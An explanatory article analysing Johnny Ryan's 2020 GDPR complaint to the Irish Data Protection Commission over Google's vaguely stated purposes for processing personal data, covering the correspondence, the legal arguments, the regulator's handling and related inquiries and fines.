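# Johnny Ryan's 2020 GDPR complaint against Google's "internal data free-for-all"

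## What Ryan asked Google and what he was told

On 16 March 2020 Johnny Ryan, an Irish privacy campaigner who then worked for the web browser company Brave, complained about Google to the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead regulator of Google's handling of personal data in the European Union. Ryan argued that Google states its reasons for using people's data so vaguely that data collected by one service, such as YouTube, can be used anywhere in the company. He called the result an "internal data free-for-all". The complaint is based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018.

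Ryan is the sole complainant in Brave's *Grounds of Complaint to the Data Protection Commission*, and the respondents are Google Ireland Limited and the American company Google LLC. Ravi Naik, a solicitor and director of the law firm AWO, drafted the document with the barrister Victoria Wakefield QC. They argue that Google has not properly said what it uses Ryan's data for and that, once it has, the DPC should decide whether those uses are lawful.

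Ryan had the right to complain because Google holds his data, but his employer, Brave, presented the complaint as its own in *Formal GDPR complaint against Google's internal data free-for-all*. Ryan wrote to Ireland's competition regulator the same day on behalf of both himself and Brave. Brave's browser competes with Google's Chrome, and a Google spokesperson dismissed "repeated allegations from a commercial competitor" in The Irish Times' *Google accused by rival of fundamental GDPR breaches*. The allegations were repeated in that Ryan had made a separate complaint in 2018 about Google's advertising auctions, which had led the DPC to open an inquiry by May 2019, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC to probe Google data use* (2019). The rivalry is a good reason to read Brave's press material sceptically, but it doesn't affect whether Google owed Ryan an answer, because people don't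 have to give reasons when they ask a company about their own data. Ryan later moved to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which now hosts its own page on the complaint.

### The rules behind the question

Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a company may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Nobody can judge whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose until the company has said what that purpose was.

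Some new uses are allowed. If a company has neither the person's consent nor a suitable law to rely on, Article 6(4) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the GDPR, requires it to work out whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. It must consider, among other things, any link between the two purposes and the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person. A use that passes this test is a compatible further use.

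Every use also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. One is consent. Another is legitimate interests, which allows a use without consent when the company's interest is real, the use is necessary and the person's rights do not outweigh that interest. A person can withdraw consent but has to object to a use based on legitimate interests, so they need to know which basis covers each use to know which right to exercise.

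Then there are the duties to inform. Articles 13 and 14 oblige a company to tell people, without waiting for a question, both the purposes of its processing and the legal basis for it. Article 13 covers data that comes from the person, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere. Article 15 works on demand. A person makes an access request, and the company must hand over a copy of the data along with facts about its use, including the purposes. Article 15 does not mention the legal basis, a gap that Google went on to use. Under Article 12 the answer must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and it must come within a month, or three months if the request is complex. (EU governments were still negotiating amendments to the GDPR in October 2026, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.)

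The complaint went to the Irish regulator, the DPC, because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which the lead regulator for a company that operates across the EU is the one in the country of its main establishment. Rooney (2018), in *Some changes to our service model in Europe*, announced for Google that its Irish subsidiary would become legally responsible for European users' data on 22 January 2019, and gave the one-stop shop as the reason. Until then the position was less clear. The French regulator fined Google 50 million euros that same month, on the view that the Irish subsidiary "did not have a decision-making power". NYU's *GDPR* treats the case as a puzzle for the one-stop shop. By the time Ryan complained, the DPC was the obvious regulator to go to, and he lives in Ireland anyway.

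### From a web form to a lawyer's letter

Ryan began by using "download my data", the tool Google offers for answering access requests, on 7 October 2019. The files arrived the same day, but they did not explain what Google did with the data in them.

On 15 October, Ryan filled in a contact form limited to 750 characters. In his message, which Brave published with the complaint, he wrote that he had already downloaded his data, but that "this does not tell me what you do with the data". He asked for the purposes of the processing and the legal basis for each one, across all Google services. He cited Article 15 for both requests, but that article entitles people to the purposes and does not mention the legal basis.

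Google replied on 14 November, just within the one-month limit. The email began with the download tool, which Ryan had said he had already used, and then described Google's privacy policy and account settings in general terms. The complaint says the reply gave no information about purposes or legal bases. That is a little harsh, since the email linked to the sections of the privacy policy on both subjects. But it contained nothing about Ryan himself, and it ended by pointing him to another form, the official one for Article 15 requests. He submitted that form on 16 December with the same question.

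Naik took over on 27 December, writing from his previous firm. He asked for the purposes of processing for each category of Ryan's data, and the legal basis for each purpose. He argued that this should not be hard to supply, since Article 30 of the GDPR obliges a company to keep a record of its processing activities and Google presumably had the information on file. On 10 January 2020 Google asked for more time and promised to give notice if it could not answer by the 16th. It sent neither an answer nor a notice by then, and Naik followed up on the 17th.

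Google sent two emails on 20 January. The one to Naik disputed his criticisms without giving reasons and described Google's "layered approach to transparency", which combines a general privacy policy with an account dashboard, pop-up notices and a guide to individual products. The other went to Ryan's own address and is missing from the complaint's chronology. In it, Google said that the purposes and legal bases vary with the services a person uses and the settings they choose. It asked Ryan to specify which services he meant, since his account had a large number attached.

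That was the closest Google came to offering an answer about Ryan in particular, and leaving it out makes his side of the story look better. The omission probably doesn't change much, because Ryan had already written twice that he meant all of them, and Google did not ask again. But his lawyers never followed up on the question, and nobody can now say whether replying "Maps and YouTube" would have got him a more precise answer.

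On 28 January, Naik instead sent a formal letter before claim, the step that precedes a lawsuit. He asked for a list of every purpose for which Google processed Ryan's data, and suggested a spreadsheet with a column for the legal basis of each purpose. He also asked for a complete and current copy of the data. He gave Google until 11 February, after which Ryan might go to court or to the DPC.

### The seven purposes

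Google met the deadline, late in the evening. It told Naik that it would send the substance to Ryan's account, and eight minutes later it did. The email to Ryan said that the purposes for which his data "may be processed" included seven set out in an appendix, each with a short illustration:

- **Provide our services**, such as processing search terms in order to return results.
- **Maintain and improve our services**, such as tracking outages, or noticing common misspellings to improve spell-check.
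- **Develop new services.** The way people organised pictures in Picasa, an old photo app, helped Google design Google Photos.
- **Provide personalised services, including content and ads.** Google Play might suggest apps based on YouTube videos a person has watched, and a search for mountain bikes might lead to ads for sports equipment on other sites.
- **Measure performance**, which covers both the design of Google's own products and reports to advertisers on their campaigns.
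- **Communicate with you**, for instance to warn of a suspicious sign-in.
- **Protect Google, our users, and the public** from fraud, abuse, security risks and technical faults.

The appendix has the same seven headings as Google's privacy policy (Google, 2019), in effect from 19 December of that year, and copies the text beneath them almost word for word, including the mention of Picasa. Ryan had asked what the company did with his data because he found the policy too vague.

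Ryan's lawyers correctly list seven purposes when they describe this email, but they count only six in the policy itself, which also has seven. They leave out "maintain and improve our services". The omission barely affects their argument, which is about how broad the headings are.

### Google's reasons

Google's email of 11 February did give reasons, which its other replies mostly did not.

Google's main argument was that a single policy is the best way to answer an Article 15 request from an account holder. An account works with any combination of Google's services, each person uses them differently, and settings change over time. Article 12 requires the answer to be concise and easy to access, and in Google's view the policy did this better than a custom document would.

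This argument has some merit, because a list of every use of every kind of data, across years of changing settings, could be too long for most people to read. But Google does know which services a person uses. Three weeks earlier, it had told Ryan that his account had a large number of services attached and that his dashboard gave an overview of them, so it could have started from that overview.

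Later guidance also went against Google on this point. In 2023, three years after the exchange, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights*. According to the EDPB, a company that answers an access request must be specific about the purposes "in the actual case of the requesting data subject", not just list general purposes. If there are several purposes, the company must say which data, or which categories of data, it uses for each. It can refer people to the wording of its privacy policy only if a tailored and updated answer would say the same thing. The EDPB does permit phrases like "if you have used this service", as long as readers can easily tell whether they are concerned, so Google would not have had to write every reply from scratch. Google could not have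 consulted this guidance in February 2020, but the EDPB was interpreting the same Article 15 that Ryan had invoked, and under its interpretation the appendix falls short.

Google's second reason, that Article 15(1) does not require a company to state its legal bases, was correct. Ryan's lawyers acknowledge this in the complaint and rest that demand on Articles 13 and 14 instead. The EDPB reads Article 15 the same way, though it recommends that companies supply the information or say where to find it. Google said it had already met Articles 13 and 14 through the "European requirements" section of its policy, though whether that section is sufficient is a separate dispute.

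Google's last reason for not sending the information to Naik was that it said it could verify who owned an account only through the account itself. This precaution is hard to fault, since giving account details to anyone with a solicitor's letterhead could expose them to the wrong people, and the EDPB accepts a login as a sufficient check in most such cases. But while this explains why the answer went to Ryan's inbox, it doesn't explain why the answer was generic, because by then Google was writing to the verified account.

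Naik replied on 13 February that the reasoning was circular, because Ryan had complained about the policy and Google kept referring him back to it. He asked for a full response within five days and sent a reminder on the 19th. On 21 February, Google sent a two-sentence answer that acknowledged his two messages, rejected his assertions about the "alleged inadequacy" of its privacy policy and practices, and reserved its position. Naik wrote on 24 February that Ryan had no option but to seek redress elsewhere, and three weeks later Ryan filed his complaint with the DPC. Brave's announcement refers to six months of requests, but the filing came a little over five months after the first download.

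The letters show that Google would not tell Ryan which of its purposes applied to which of his data, even after repeated requests and with a lawsuit in prospect, but they don't show how his data moved around inside the company. Google says in its policy that it may combine information from different services for the listed purposes, and gives the example of a person who watches guitar videos on YouTube and then sees an ad for guitar lessons on another site. It also says that it gives access to personal information only to staff who need it for their work. Google could have listed the same seven broad headings whether its internal controls were tight or almost absent. Ryan cannot see what happens to his data, so in the complaint he says he is "concerned" that it enters a free-for-all. Brave, in its announcement, treats the free-for-all as a fact. To support that claim, Ryan needed evidence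 from somewhere other than Google's replies, and he had spent weeks compiling a table of Google's purposes from its public documents.

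## The evidence and the legal argument

With the complaint, Ryan's lawyers filed Brave's *Inside the black box*, his 29-page table of Google's purposes for processing data. It quotes almost 100 documents that Google wrote for its users, business clients, technology partners, developers and lawmakers. Most rows start with a purpose in Google's own words. The other columns cover the category, any further purposes Ryan could find, the data collected, any sharing outside Google, examples, and the legal basis. The legal basis is usually listed as "Unknown". The lawyers say the table indicates "hundreds of purposes", compared with the six they counted in Google's privacy policy.

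### Four uses of data

The rows on YouTube History are the best evidence for a free-for-all. Google tells people that it may use the record of what they watch and search for "in any Google service where you are signed in", to give them "more personalised experiences". Ryan gives separate rows to uses such as recommendations, advertising and resuming a half-watched video. Under legal basis, he writes that Google appears to claim "a sort of conflated consent", because it describes all these uses together when a person signs up. Google's wording limits the purpose to personalisation but doesn't limit which services can use the data.

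Location History works in a similar way. Google records where a person's devices go, even when the person isn't using Maps or Search, and uses the data for things ranging from commuting tips to automatic albums in Google Photos. Someone who often visits ski resorts might see an ad for ski equipment on YouTube. Ryan complained that Google signs new users into everything by default, according to IAPP's *Brave adds GDPR complaint to Irish DPC's plate*, but several of his own rows quote Google describing Location History as opt-in. For those who did opt in, the question is whether they could tell that they were agreeing to ads based on their location as well as to the map.

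Search can also draw on Gmail, Google Photos and Calendar, so a person who types "my dentist appointment" gets an answer from their own records. Ryan enters "Unknown" for the legal basis. The data does move from one service to another, but it moves because the person asked for it, and probably few people would want a regulator to stop that.

Ryan did find a legal basis for "maintain and improve" services. Google claims a legitimate interest in "providing, maintaining, and improving our services to meet the needs of our users". Ryan says this purpose "appears to be boundless", and the legal basis is little help without a clearer purpose. Google's examples of improvement include both finding commonly misspelled search terms and analysing how people interact with ads, and the balance between Google's interest and a person's rights could easily differ between the two.

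### Weak points in the table

Brave admits that the table is incomplete and that some entries may duplicate others. Its roughly 230 rows contain considerable repetition. Three include the same sentence about protecting people from harm, and several list the use of YouTube history to improve recommendations, in slightly different words. Merging the repeats would leave around two hundred purposes or fewer, so "hundreds" somewhat overstates the number.

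Many of the remaining rows describe ordinary features, such as spell-check, the delivery of an order, or the check-in button that Gmail creates from a flight confirmation. EU regulators accept that one overall purpose can cover several related operations, so a long list of features doesn't prove that there are as many purposes. But Google often introduces its purposes with "such as", and nobody outside the company can count what it left out. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many purposes Google has, since it could be too high or too low, but Ryan's legal argument requires only that the stated purposes are vague.

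Ryan's "Unknown" entries are also less alarming than they look. They mark purposes that he did not match to a legal basis, and he could have matched some of them. In the row on protecting Google from fraud and abuse, he records a legitimate interest in preventing harm to "Google, our users, or the public", but he puts "Unknown" in the rows on protecting users and the public from the same things. He also puts "Unknown" for complying with the law, where legal obligation is the obvious legal basis. Still, people shouldn't have to work out the legal basis for themselves.

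A more serious limitation is that the table shows only what Google says it does or may do. It contains no internal documents, system logs or staff testimony. In the grounds of complaint that Brave published, the lawyers concede that Ryan relied partly on inference. For example, Google says it personalises experiences "both on and off Google", and Ryan suggests this may indicate data sharing with an unknowable number of business partners. It could equally mean that Google places ads on other companies' sites and shares very little data with them.

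The most damaging rows in the table come from Google's written answers to a US congressional subcommittee on antitrust. Google told the subcommittee that Ad Manager, its system for publishers who sell advertising space, collects data to forecast traffic, limit how often a person sees the same ad, and maximise publishers' income. The lawyers point out that some of the purposes in the table do not appear in the privacy policy or in anything linked to it. Since Google gave Congress this much detail, it could have been more precise with Ryan.

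### How specific is specific enough?

The legal argument begins with the undisputed rule that purposes must be "specified" and "explicit". The lawyers note that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires "specified purposes". They quote Advocate General Kokott, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who connected this rule with foreseeability, meaning that people need to know what will happen to their data in time to adjust their behaviour. But the GDPR doesn't define how much detail is enough.

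The lawyers rely for this on guidance from the EU's national regulators, in particular the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017). The Working Party, the forerunner of the EDPB, gives "We may use your personal data to develop new services" as an example of poor practice, because readers cannot tell what the services are or how the data will help. It objects to "offer personalised services" for a similar reason. Two of the seven purposes that Google sent Ryan use nearly the same words. In one of the good examples, a website tells readers that it will record which articles they click on and use that record to target ads to them on the same site.

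Google could reply that the guidelines are not law. The Article 29 Working Party offers them as "interpretative assistance", and a court might read the GDPR differently. But this is a weak defence before the DPC, because the Irish regulator was a member of the Working Party when it adopted them.

The regulators' earlier opinion on purpose limitation, from 2013, is less strict. As the lawyers quote it, a purpose such as "improving users' experience" will "usually" fail the test if it comes "without more detail". Ryan left out that qualification when he wrote to Ireland's competition regulator in Brave's *Competition law concerns in respect of Google’s data protection infringements* (2020), saying that the opinion "explicitly ruled out" such descriptions.

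Google does add detail through examples, which give it a reasonable defence on advertising but a poor one on new services. The Picasa example under "develop new services" describes a product that Google has already launched, and gives no idea what it might develop next. The mountain-bike example for advertising is much closer to what the Working Party wants. Ryan's table even quotes Google's list of the information behind personalised ads, including age range, past searches and activity on other devices.

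The lawyers' best criticism is probably that the policy does not connect purposes to services, a problem that more examples would not fix. Someone who uses Maps cannot tell which purposes apply to the data it collects. The lawyers checked Google's separate page about location data and found a few lines about driving directions, nearby search results, busy restaurants and security. They could not work out from these how Google's advertising business uses data from Maps.

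Google's other defence is that it presents the information in layers, with a general policy on top and links to the detail underneath. The Article 29 Working Party recommends this, partly to avoid "information fatigue". A complete list might be as long as Ryan's 29-page table, which few people would read. But the Working Party also wants the full information to be available in one place for anyone who wants it. Google could publish a short notice for most people and keep a full list for the few who ask, as Ryan repeatedly did.

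### The French decision

Ryan's lawyers had a precedent in the fine that the French regulator, CNIL, imposed on Google in January 2019. CNIL acted on complaints from two campaign groups, one of which had a mandate from 10,000 people. According to the EDPB's *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019), CNIL fined Google for lack of transparency, inadequate information and lack of valid consent to personalised ads. The lawyers cite CNIL's findings that Google spread the information across too many documents, made it hard to find, and left people unable to understand the consequences for them.

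The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected Google's appeal against the fine on 19 June 2020, three months after Ryan filed his complaint. By then, both a regulator and a court had accepted criticisms very similar to his.

CNIL found that Google had breached its duties to inform people and the rules on consent, but it did not find a breach of purpose limitation, which is the centre of Ryan's case. It was also looking at an earlier version of the policy. The decision makes it likely that Google's explanations were inadequate in 2020 too, but it doesn't establish that Google used data for incompatible purposes.

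### What else fails if the purposes are vague

According to the grounds of complaint, Google's vaguely stated purposes lead to other breaches. Consent, including explicit consent for sensitive data such as health information, must be for specific purposes. A company that relies on legitimate interests must identify them. Companies must also collect no more data than their purpose requires, keep the data accurate, and delete it when it is no longer needed for that purpose. The lawyers argue that nobody can check any of this against a purpose as vague as "develop new services".

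This argument is convincing for consent, which depends on what a person understood when they agreed. If the description was too vague to understand, the consent is defective, whatever Google later did with the data. The argument is also fairly convincing for legitimate interests, because people can't object to a use they don't know about, and Google's policy explains these interests with a list that begins "for things like".

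The argument is weaker for the limits on how much data Google may collect and how long it may keep that data. Those limits concern what the company does, and Google might keep precise internal records, collect only what it needs and delete it on time, while telling the public very little. It would then have broken its duty to inform people, but not the limits. The lawyers write that there "will be" infringements of these rules, but their argument only gives the DPC a good reason to investigate.

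### Does the law require a ring fence?

Brave went further in its public announcement than its lawyers did, saying that purpose limitation requires organisations to "internally ring-fence personal data" and to use it only for the "narrow purpose" for which it was collected.

The GDPR does not say this. Article 5(1)(b) allows compatible further use and does not contain the word "narrow". The rule also separates purposes, whereas Brave described separating parts of a business. A single purpose, such as protecting an account from intruders, can reasonably cover every service the account works with. YouTube could break the rule even with data that never leaves YouTube, if it used the data for an incompatible purpose. The grounds of complaint quote the GDPR's test and do not mention ring-fencing.

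Google can also point to its policy, which says from the outset that it uses information from "all our services" for the listed purposes. On that view, using YouTube data to inform an ad elsewhere serves one of the purposes for which Google collected the data, so Google doesn't need to show that the use is compatible with the original purpose.

But this only works if the listed purposes are specific enough. If a company could collect data to "improve services" and then treat any improvement as part of the original purpose, the rule would limit almost nothing. Ryan can win this argument even if the law imposes no duty to ring-fence data, as long as the DPC decides that Google's listed purposes are too vague. Google would then have to name narrower purposes and justify each use of data against them.

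Google did not make these arguments in public. Its spokesperson dismissed the complaint as coming from a "commercial competitor" and told IAPP that the allegations "don't stand up to serious scrutiny". The spokesperson added that 20 million people visit their Google accounts every day to make choices about their data, and that Google's explanations are clear about "how data is stored and the choices users have". Ryan had asked what the data was for, not how it was stored or what choices users had, and the number of people who visit a settings page has no bearing on that question.

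### What Ryan requested and what Brave promised

The complaint first asks the DPC to make Google give Ryan a full list of the purposes for which it has used his data, with the legal basis for each, and to issue an enforcement notice if necessary. His lawyers say the DPC should also consider an audit, so that it and the public can find out what Google does with data. Ryan would wait to see the list before making further submissions about whether the uses are lawful. The DPC might then order Google to stop any that are not.

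Brave said publicly that enforcement would be "tantamount to a functional separation" of Google. Functional separation means stopping a company's services from sharing data freely with each other, without changing who owns them. The complaint does not request this, but Brave said users would bring it about themselves once Google could no longer opt them into everything or bundle several purposes into one request for consent.

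The reason for wanting this is what Ryan calls a "cascading monopoly". Writing to the competition regulator for Brave, he points out that Google has more than 90 per cent of the search market in most EU countries. He quotes the economists Daniele Condorelli and Jorge Padilla, who describe how a company in that position can use "privacy policy tying", in which a single policy covers all its services so that it can combine the data from its dominant service with data from a new market. The combined data brings in more money, which pays for the new service and makes it hard for rivals to compete. The new service also supplies more data, which protects the original monopoly and helps the company move into the next market.

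In one row of Ryan's table, for example, Google says that a person's activity on YouTube or Search could affect the ads they see in Gmail. A rival email provider without a video site or a search engine has much less data to target ads with.

Ryan also says in his letter that Google kept the data from its different services separate until 2012, when it announced that it would combine them. European regulators wrote to Google's chief executive that year to say that the new policy let the company "combine almost any data from any services for any purposes". In 2016 Google deleted a promise not to combine data from DoubleClick, its advertising business, with identifiable information unless people opted in.

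This history makes the theory plausible but doesn't prove it. Condorelli and Padilla say only that such a company "may be able to monopolize" the new market. Ryan doesn't name a market that Google won in this way, or try to separate the effect of data from the effects of Google's money or the quality of its products. His strongest evidence concerns advertising. In Brave's *Failure to enforce the GDPR enables Google’s monopoly* (2020), a submission to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), he quotes the authority's finding that other platforms have far less data for targeting ads than Google and Facebook do.

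The submission also explains how a list of purposes is supposed to lead to separation. Google would have to ask for consent to each purpose separately. It could not rely on legitimate interests instead, because much of its data reveals things like health or political opinions or lets Google infer them, and using such data generally requires explicit consent. Withdrawing consent would have to be as easy as giving it. People could then refuse to let the rest of Google use their YouTube data, and each service would have to compete for data on its own merits.

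The argument is weakest where it moves from listing purposes to requiring consent. Many of the uses in Ryan's table, such as fixing faults or preventing fraud, could rest on another legal basis, and Google would certainly dispute how much of its data is sensitive. A consent requirement would also change little if most people clicked "accept" for each purpose, because Google would then have valid consent to go on combining their data. Ryan and the legal scholar Orla Lynskey had been more careful in 2019, when they told the CMA that enforcement "could lead to a 'soft' break-up".

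The CMA's interim report suggested that consent rules might favour large companies, because a company with many services can ask once for all of them, while a smaller rival gets consent for just one. Brave replied that bundling consent in this way is unlawful and that Google benefits only because regulators don't enforce the law. This is a good legal answer, but it doesn't establish how many people would refuse if Google asked them properly.

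Brave had made the competition argument earlier, in *Why GDPR is Kryptonite to Google & Facebook on Anti-Trust* (2018), a submission to the EU's competition commissioner dated a year before Ryan downloaded his data. The submission proposed purpose limitation as a tool against both companies. Brave already had a use in mind for the answer Ryan sought, though he was still entitled to it.

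## How the Irish regulator handled it and where else the argument went

In March 2020 Ryan told IAPP that he thought the DPC "will deliver", though he expected to hear nothing for four to six months. He considered the new complaint much more important than his 2018 one about advertising auctions. A DPC spokesman said it was too soon to comment on the complaint because the regulator was still assessing its content. The DPC has made no other known public comment and has no known published decision on the complaint.

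The DPC may still have acted on the complaint. It can write to a complainant in private, help the two sides settle, or wait for a related investigation to finish. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the DPC had concluded 1,519 of the 1,927 cross-border complaints it had received as lead regulator since 2018. Ryan's could be among those or the 408 still open.

The DPC can also act on a complaint years after receiving it. In 2018 a Facebook user complained that the company would not give him his data from "Hive", an internal data warehouse. The DPC sent Meta, Facebook's owner, a preliminary draft decision in October 2025. The draft proposes fines of up to €430 million, and the High Court rejected Meta's challenge to it in May 2026, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026).

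### What the DPC owes a complainant

Article 57(1)(f) of the GDPR requires a regulator to handle complaints, investigate them "to the extent appropriate", and tell the complainant about the progress and outcome within a reasonable period. Section 122 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 sets out how the DPC should do this. It can try to arrange an amicable settlement, and if that works, the complaint counts as withdrawn. Otherwise it must reject or dismiss the complaint, give advice, serve an enforcement notice on the company, open an inquiry, or take other action it thinks appropriate. It must then tell the complainant in writing what it has done.

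Ryan and Helen Dixon, then the Data Protection Commissioner, disagreed about how much this requires. Both gave evidence to the Irish parliament's justice committee on 27 April 2021, by which time Ryan was at the ICCL. Dixon said the DPC's only obligation was "to handle a complaint to the extent appropriate". She said it had to seek an amicable resolution and, failing that, "produce an outcome, which may not be a decision". Ryan (2021) replied in *Responding to Data Protection Commissioner's remarks at the Justice Committee Hearing* that the DPC must investigate every complaint that is not withdrawn and report the outcome.

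Dixon and Ryan both simplified the law. Dixon's "only obligation" leaves out the duty to report back within a reasonable period. Ryan accepts that the DPC decides how far to investigate, but his "every complaint" is hard to reconcile with the DPC's power to reject a complaint, unless reading the papers counts as an investigation. Dixon was right that the DPC doesn't owe everyone a formal decision, and Ryan concedes that the action it takes need not include one.

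So Ryan could expect an answer to his 2020 complaint, but not necessarily a ruling on whether Google's purposes were specific enough. If Google had settled by sending him a better list of purposes, the legal question would have remained open for everyone else.

### The 2018 complaint in court

Ryan's earlier complaint is the best guide to how long the DPC may make a complainant wait. In September 2018 he complained about real-time bidding, the auctions in which Google sends information about a person to companies that might want to show them an ad. His "principal concern" was security, because nobody controls what those companies do with the data.

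In May 2019 the DPC opened an own-volition inquiry, an investigation that it starts on its own initiative and whose scope it sets itself. According to the Law Society Gazette's *DPC to probe Google use of personalised data* (2019), it would examine transparency, data minimisation and retention in Google's Ad Exchange. (Some accounts attribute this inquiry to the 2020 complaint, but it opened ten months before Ryan filed that one.)

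The DPC left security out. It told Ryan it would finish its own inquiry first and then investigate whatever remained of his complaint. In January 2022 it drew up a statement of the issues it would examine, which still omitted security, according to ICCL (2023). Ryan asked the High Court to declare that the DPC had failed to investigate his complaint with due diligence or within a reasonable period, and to order it to proceed with the security part.

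The Irish Times' *Court backs Data Protection Commission over Google inquiry* (2023) reported that the court dismissed his case on 28 August 2023. Mr Justice Simons regarded the delay as a "sequencing decision", according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Ryan v Data Protection Commission*. He held that the DPC could weigh the seriousness of the alleged breach, its own resources and fairness to the company under investigation. The security complaint overlapped substantially with issues already in the inquiry, and the DPC had kept Ryan informed of its reasons.

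Ryan appealed and lost again in June 2024 ([2024] IECA 152). Mr Justice Binchy said he could "find no error" in the High Court's conclusion, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Court dismisses claim data watchdog failed to investigate alleged breach by Google*. The Court of Appeal reasoned that if the DPC found no legal basis for the auctions, it would very likely stop them, which might leave nothing to decide about their security. But the court also said that the duty to handle complaints is absolute, and considered it important that the DPC had promised to investigate anything the inquiry left over.

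This reasoning works well when the inquiry is quick, since investigating the same auctions twice would waste time, but it becomes less convincing as the years pass. After the High Court ruling, ICCL's *Statement on High Court decision on DPC failure* (2023) complained of a five-year deferral during which the alleged breach continued. More than two years later, *Irish Google adtech probe draft conclusion due in early 2026, official says* (Newman, 2025) reported that a DPC commissioner expected preliminary conclusions in the first quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether the DPC met that date. Even if it did, other EU regulators would have to review a draft decision before the DPC could finish the inquiry and return to Ryan's 2018 complaint.

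The judgments let the DPC postpone a complaint but not ignore it. The DPC won because it had a related inquiry under way, explained the delay and promised to return to the rest of the complaint. Under Article 78 of the GDPR, a complainant can go to court if the regulator doesn't handle the complaint or gives no update on it for three months. If the DPC had never replied to Ryan's 2020 complaint, he would have a strong case. If it had told him to wait for a related inquiry, he would probably have to show that the overlap was small or that the delay had become disproportionate. Since he lost in both courts, no ruling establishes how long a delay is too long.

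Other regulators have more influence than complainants. In January 2025 the EU's General Court confirmed that the EDPB can order the DPC to investigate further issues (Bollard, *Data protection*). The EDPB can do this only once the DPC has a draft decision that other regulators can object to, so the power doesn't help while the DPC is still investigating. Bollard expected a new EU regulation on the timely completion of cross-border cases to apply from early 2027.

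### Inquiries closer to Ryan's complaint

The 2020 complaint is about what Google does with data internally, which the inquiry into its auctions was not designed to examine. Two other DPC inquiries into Google are more closely related to that subject, but both followed complaints from consumer groups, not Ryan.

The DPC opened one of them, on location data, in February 2020, a month before Ryan complained. It fined Google €403 million on 21 September 2026 and gave it six months to comply. The Data Protection Commission (2026) found that Google's processing in Location History and in Web & App Activity, a setting that records what people do on Google services, was neither lawful nor fair. It also found that Google had kept the location data for too long and had broken its transparency duties for both features and for Location Accuracy, an Android feature that helps determine a phone's location.

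The decision covers May 2018 to 4 February 2020, which includes most of Ryan's correspondence with Google. Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner, said people "could have been unaware that their location was being used" to influence them with ads. The DPC's findings largely support Ryan on this point.

They don't settle his main argument, because the DPC's announcement mentions no breach of purpose limitation. The DPC said it would publish the full decision later, and its reasoning may show how specific it thinks a purpose must be. *Ireland's DPC fines Google 2,951 days after demanding an urgent answer* (Rijo, 2026) reports Google's response that the case concerned old policies it had since updated. Those updates are relevant to whether Google complies with the law today, but not to whether it did when Ryan asked his question. The article's title refers to "urgent" questions about location data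 that the DPC first sent Google in August 2018. Ryan remarked on LinkedIn that "urgent" had meant more than eight years.

The other inquiry began in October 2023, after complaints from consumer agencies in six countries. It examines what Google tells people when they create an account, and whether the choices it offers amount to valid consent for web and app activity, YouTube history and personalised ads. Ryan had made much the same criticism when he wrote of "conflated consent". Google asked the High Court to quash the inquiry, arguing among other things that the DPC had not checked whether the complaints were valid. The judge wanted to hear from the DPC before deciding whether to let the challenge proceed, as reported in Echo Live's *Google Ireland challenges DPC decision to launch investigation into data processing*.

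Under the 2024 judgment, the DPC could probably justify making Ryan wait for this inquiry, at least on consent. The wait would be harder to justify for the rest of his complaint, since he wants to know every purpose for which Google uses his data, and only some of those purposes depend on choices at sign-up.

The DPC also enforced the rules Ryan relied on against LinkedIn, fining it €310 million in October 2024 over its use of data for behavioural analysis and targeted ads. The DPC found that LinkedIn could not rely on consent, contract or legitimate interests, and had not properly told people its purposes and legal bases. So the DPC is willing to punish a large company for poor explanations, although LinkedIn has appealed against the whole decision.

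### The argument over the DPC's record

By the end of 2020 the DPC had taken the lead in 196 EU cases and issued final decisions in four. Ulrich Kelber, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, gave these figures in a letter to the European Parliament. ICCL's *Economic & Reputational Risk of the DPC's Failure to Uphold EU Data Rights* (2021) used them to argue that the DPC was the "bottleneck" for enforcement against Google and other big technology companies.

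In *5-Minute Opening Statement*, Dixon told the justice committee that the DPC had handled 10,151 cases in 2020, concluded 60 per cent of that year's complaints within the year and had 87 statutory inquiries in progress. She pointed out that the GDPR makes the DPC share decisions about multinational companies with other regulators, so it could not set the pace alone, and that it had little case law to guide it. She rejected the charge that the DPC was deliberately refusing to regulate these companies.

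Dixon's total covers all the DPC's casework, most of which has nothing to do with Google or Facebook, while Kelber counted only final decisions. A case that ended in a settlement would still look unfinished in Kelber's count, so the ICCL was too quick to call the remaining 98 per cent a "backlog". But an amicable settlement can't establish what the law requires for every Google user. The number of formal decisions is therefore the better measure for complaints like Ryan's, and there were only four.

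Dixon's point about sharing decisions is fair, but it explains only part of the delay. Other regulators can formally object once the DPC gives them a draft, but after six years the auction inquiry had not produced even preliminary conclusions.

The DPC now fines much more heavily than it once did, and issued €4.04 billion in fines between May 2018 and the end of 2025. It also has three commissioners, as the ICCL recommended in 2021. Collecting the money is slower because a court must first confirm each fine, and the DPC collected just €125,000 in 2025. Companies also appeal. In LinkedIn's case, the High Court spent three days in December 2025 on preliminary questions, such as whether the company could introduce new evidence. If Ryan won a decision against Google, he could expect a similar wait before it had much effect.

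### Separation through competition law

Brave also wrote about the complaint to the European Commission and to the German, British, French and Irish competition authorities. Ryan hoped they would work with data protection regulators, but none of the five is known to have opened a case as a result.

The EU has since adopted rules that do part of what he wanted. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", large technology companies that many businesses depend on to reach customers. According to ICCL's *Meta's internal use of data and the DMA* (2022), Article 5(2) bars a gatekeeper from automatically combining or cross-using personal data from its different "core platform services". The gatekeeper needs people's consent, which must meet the GDPR's standard.

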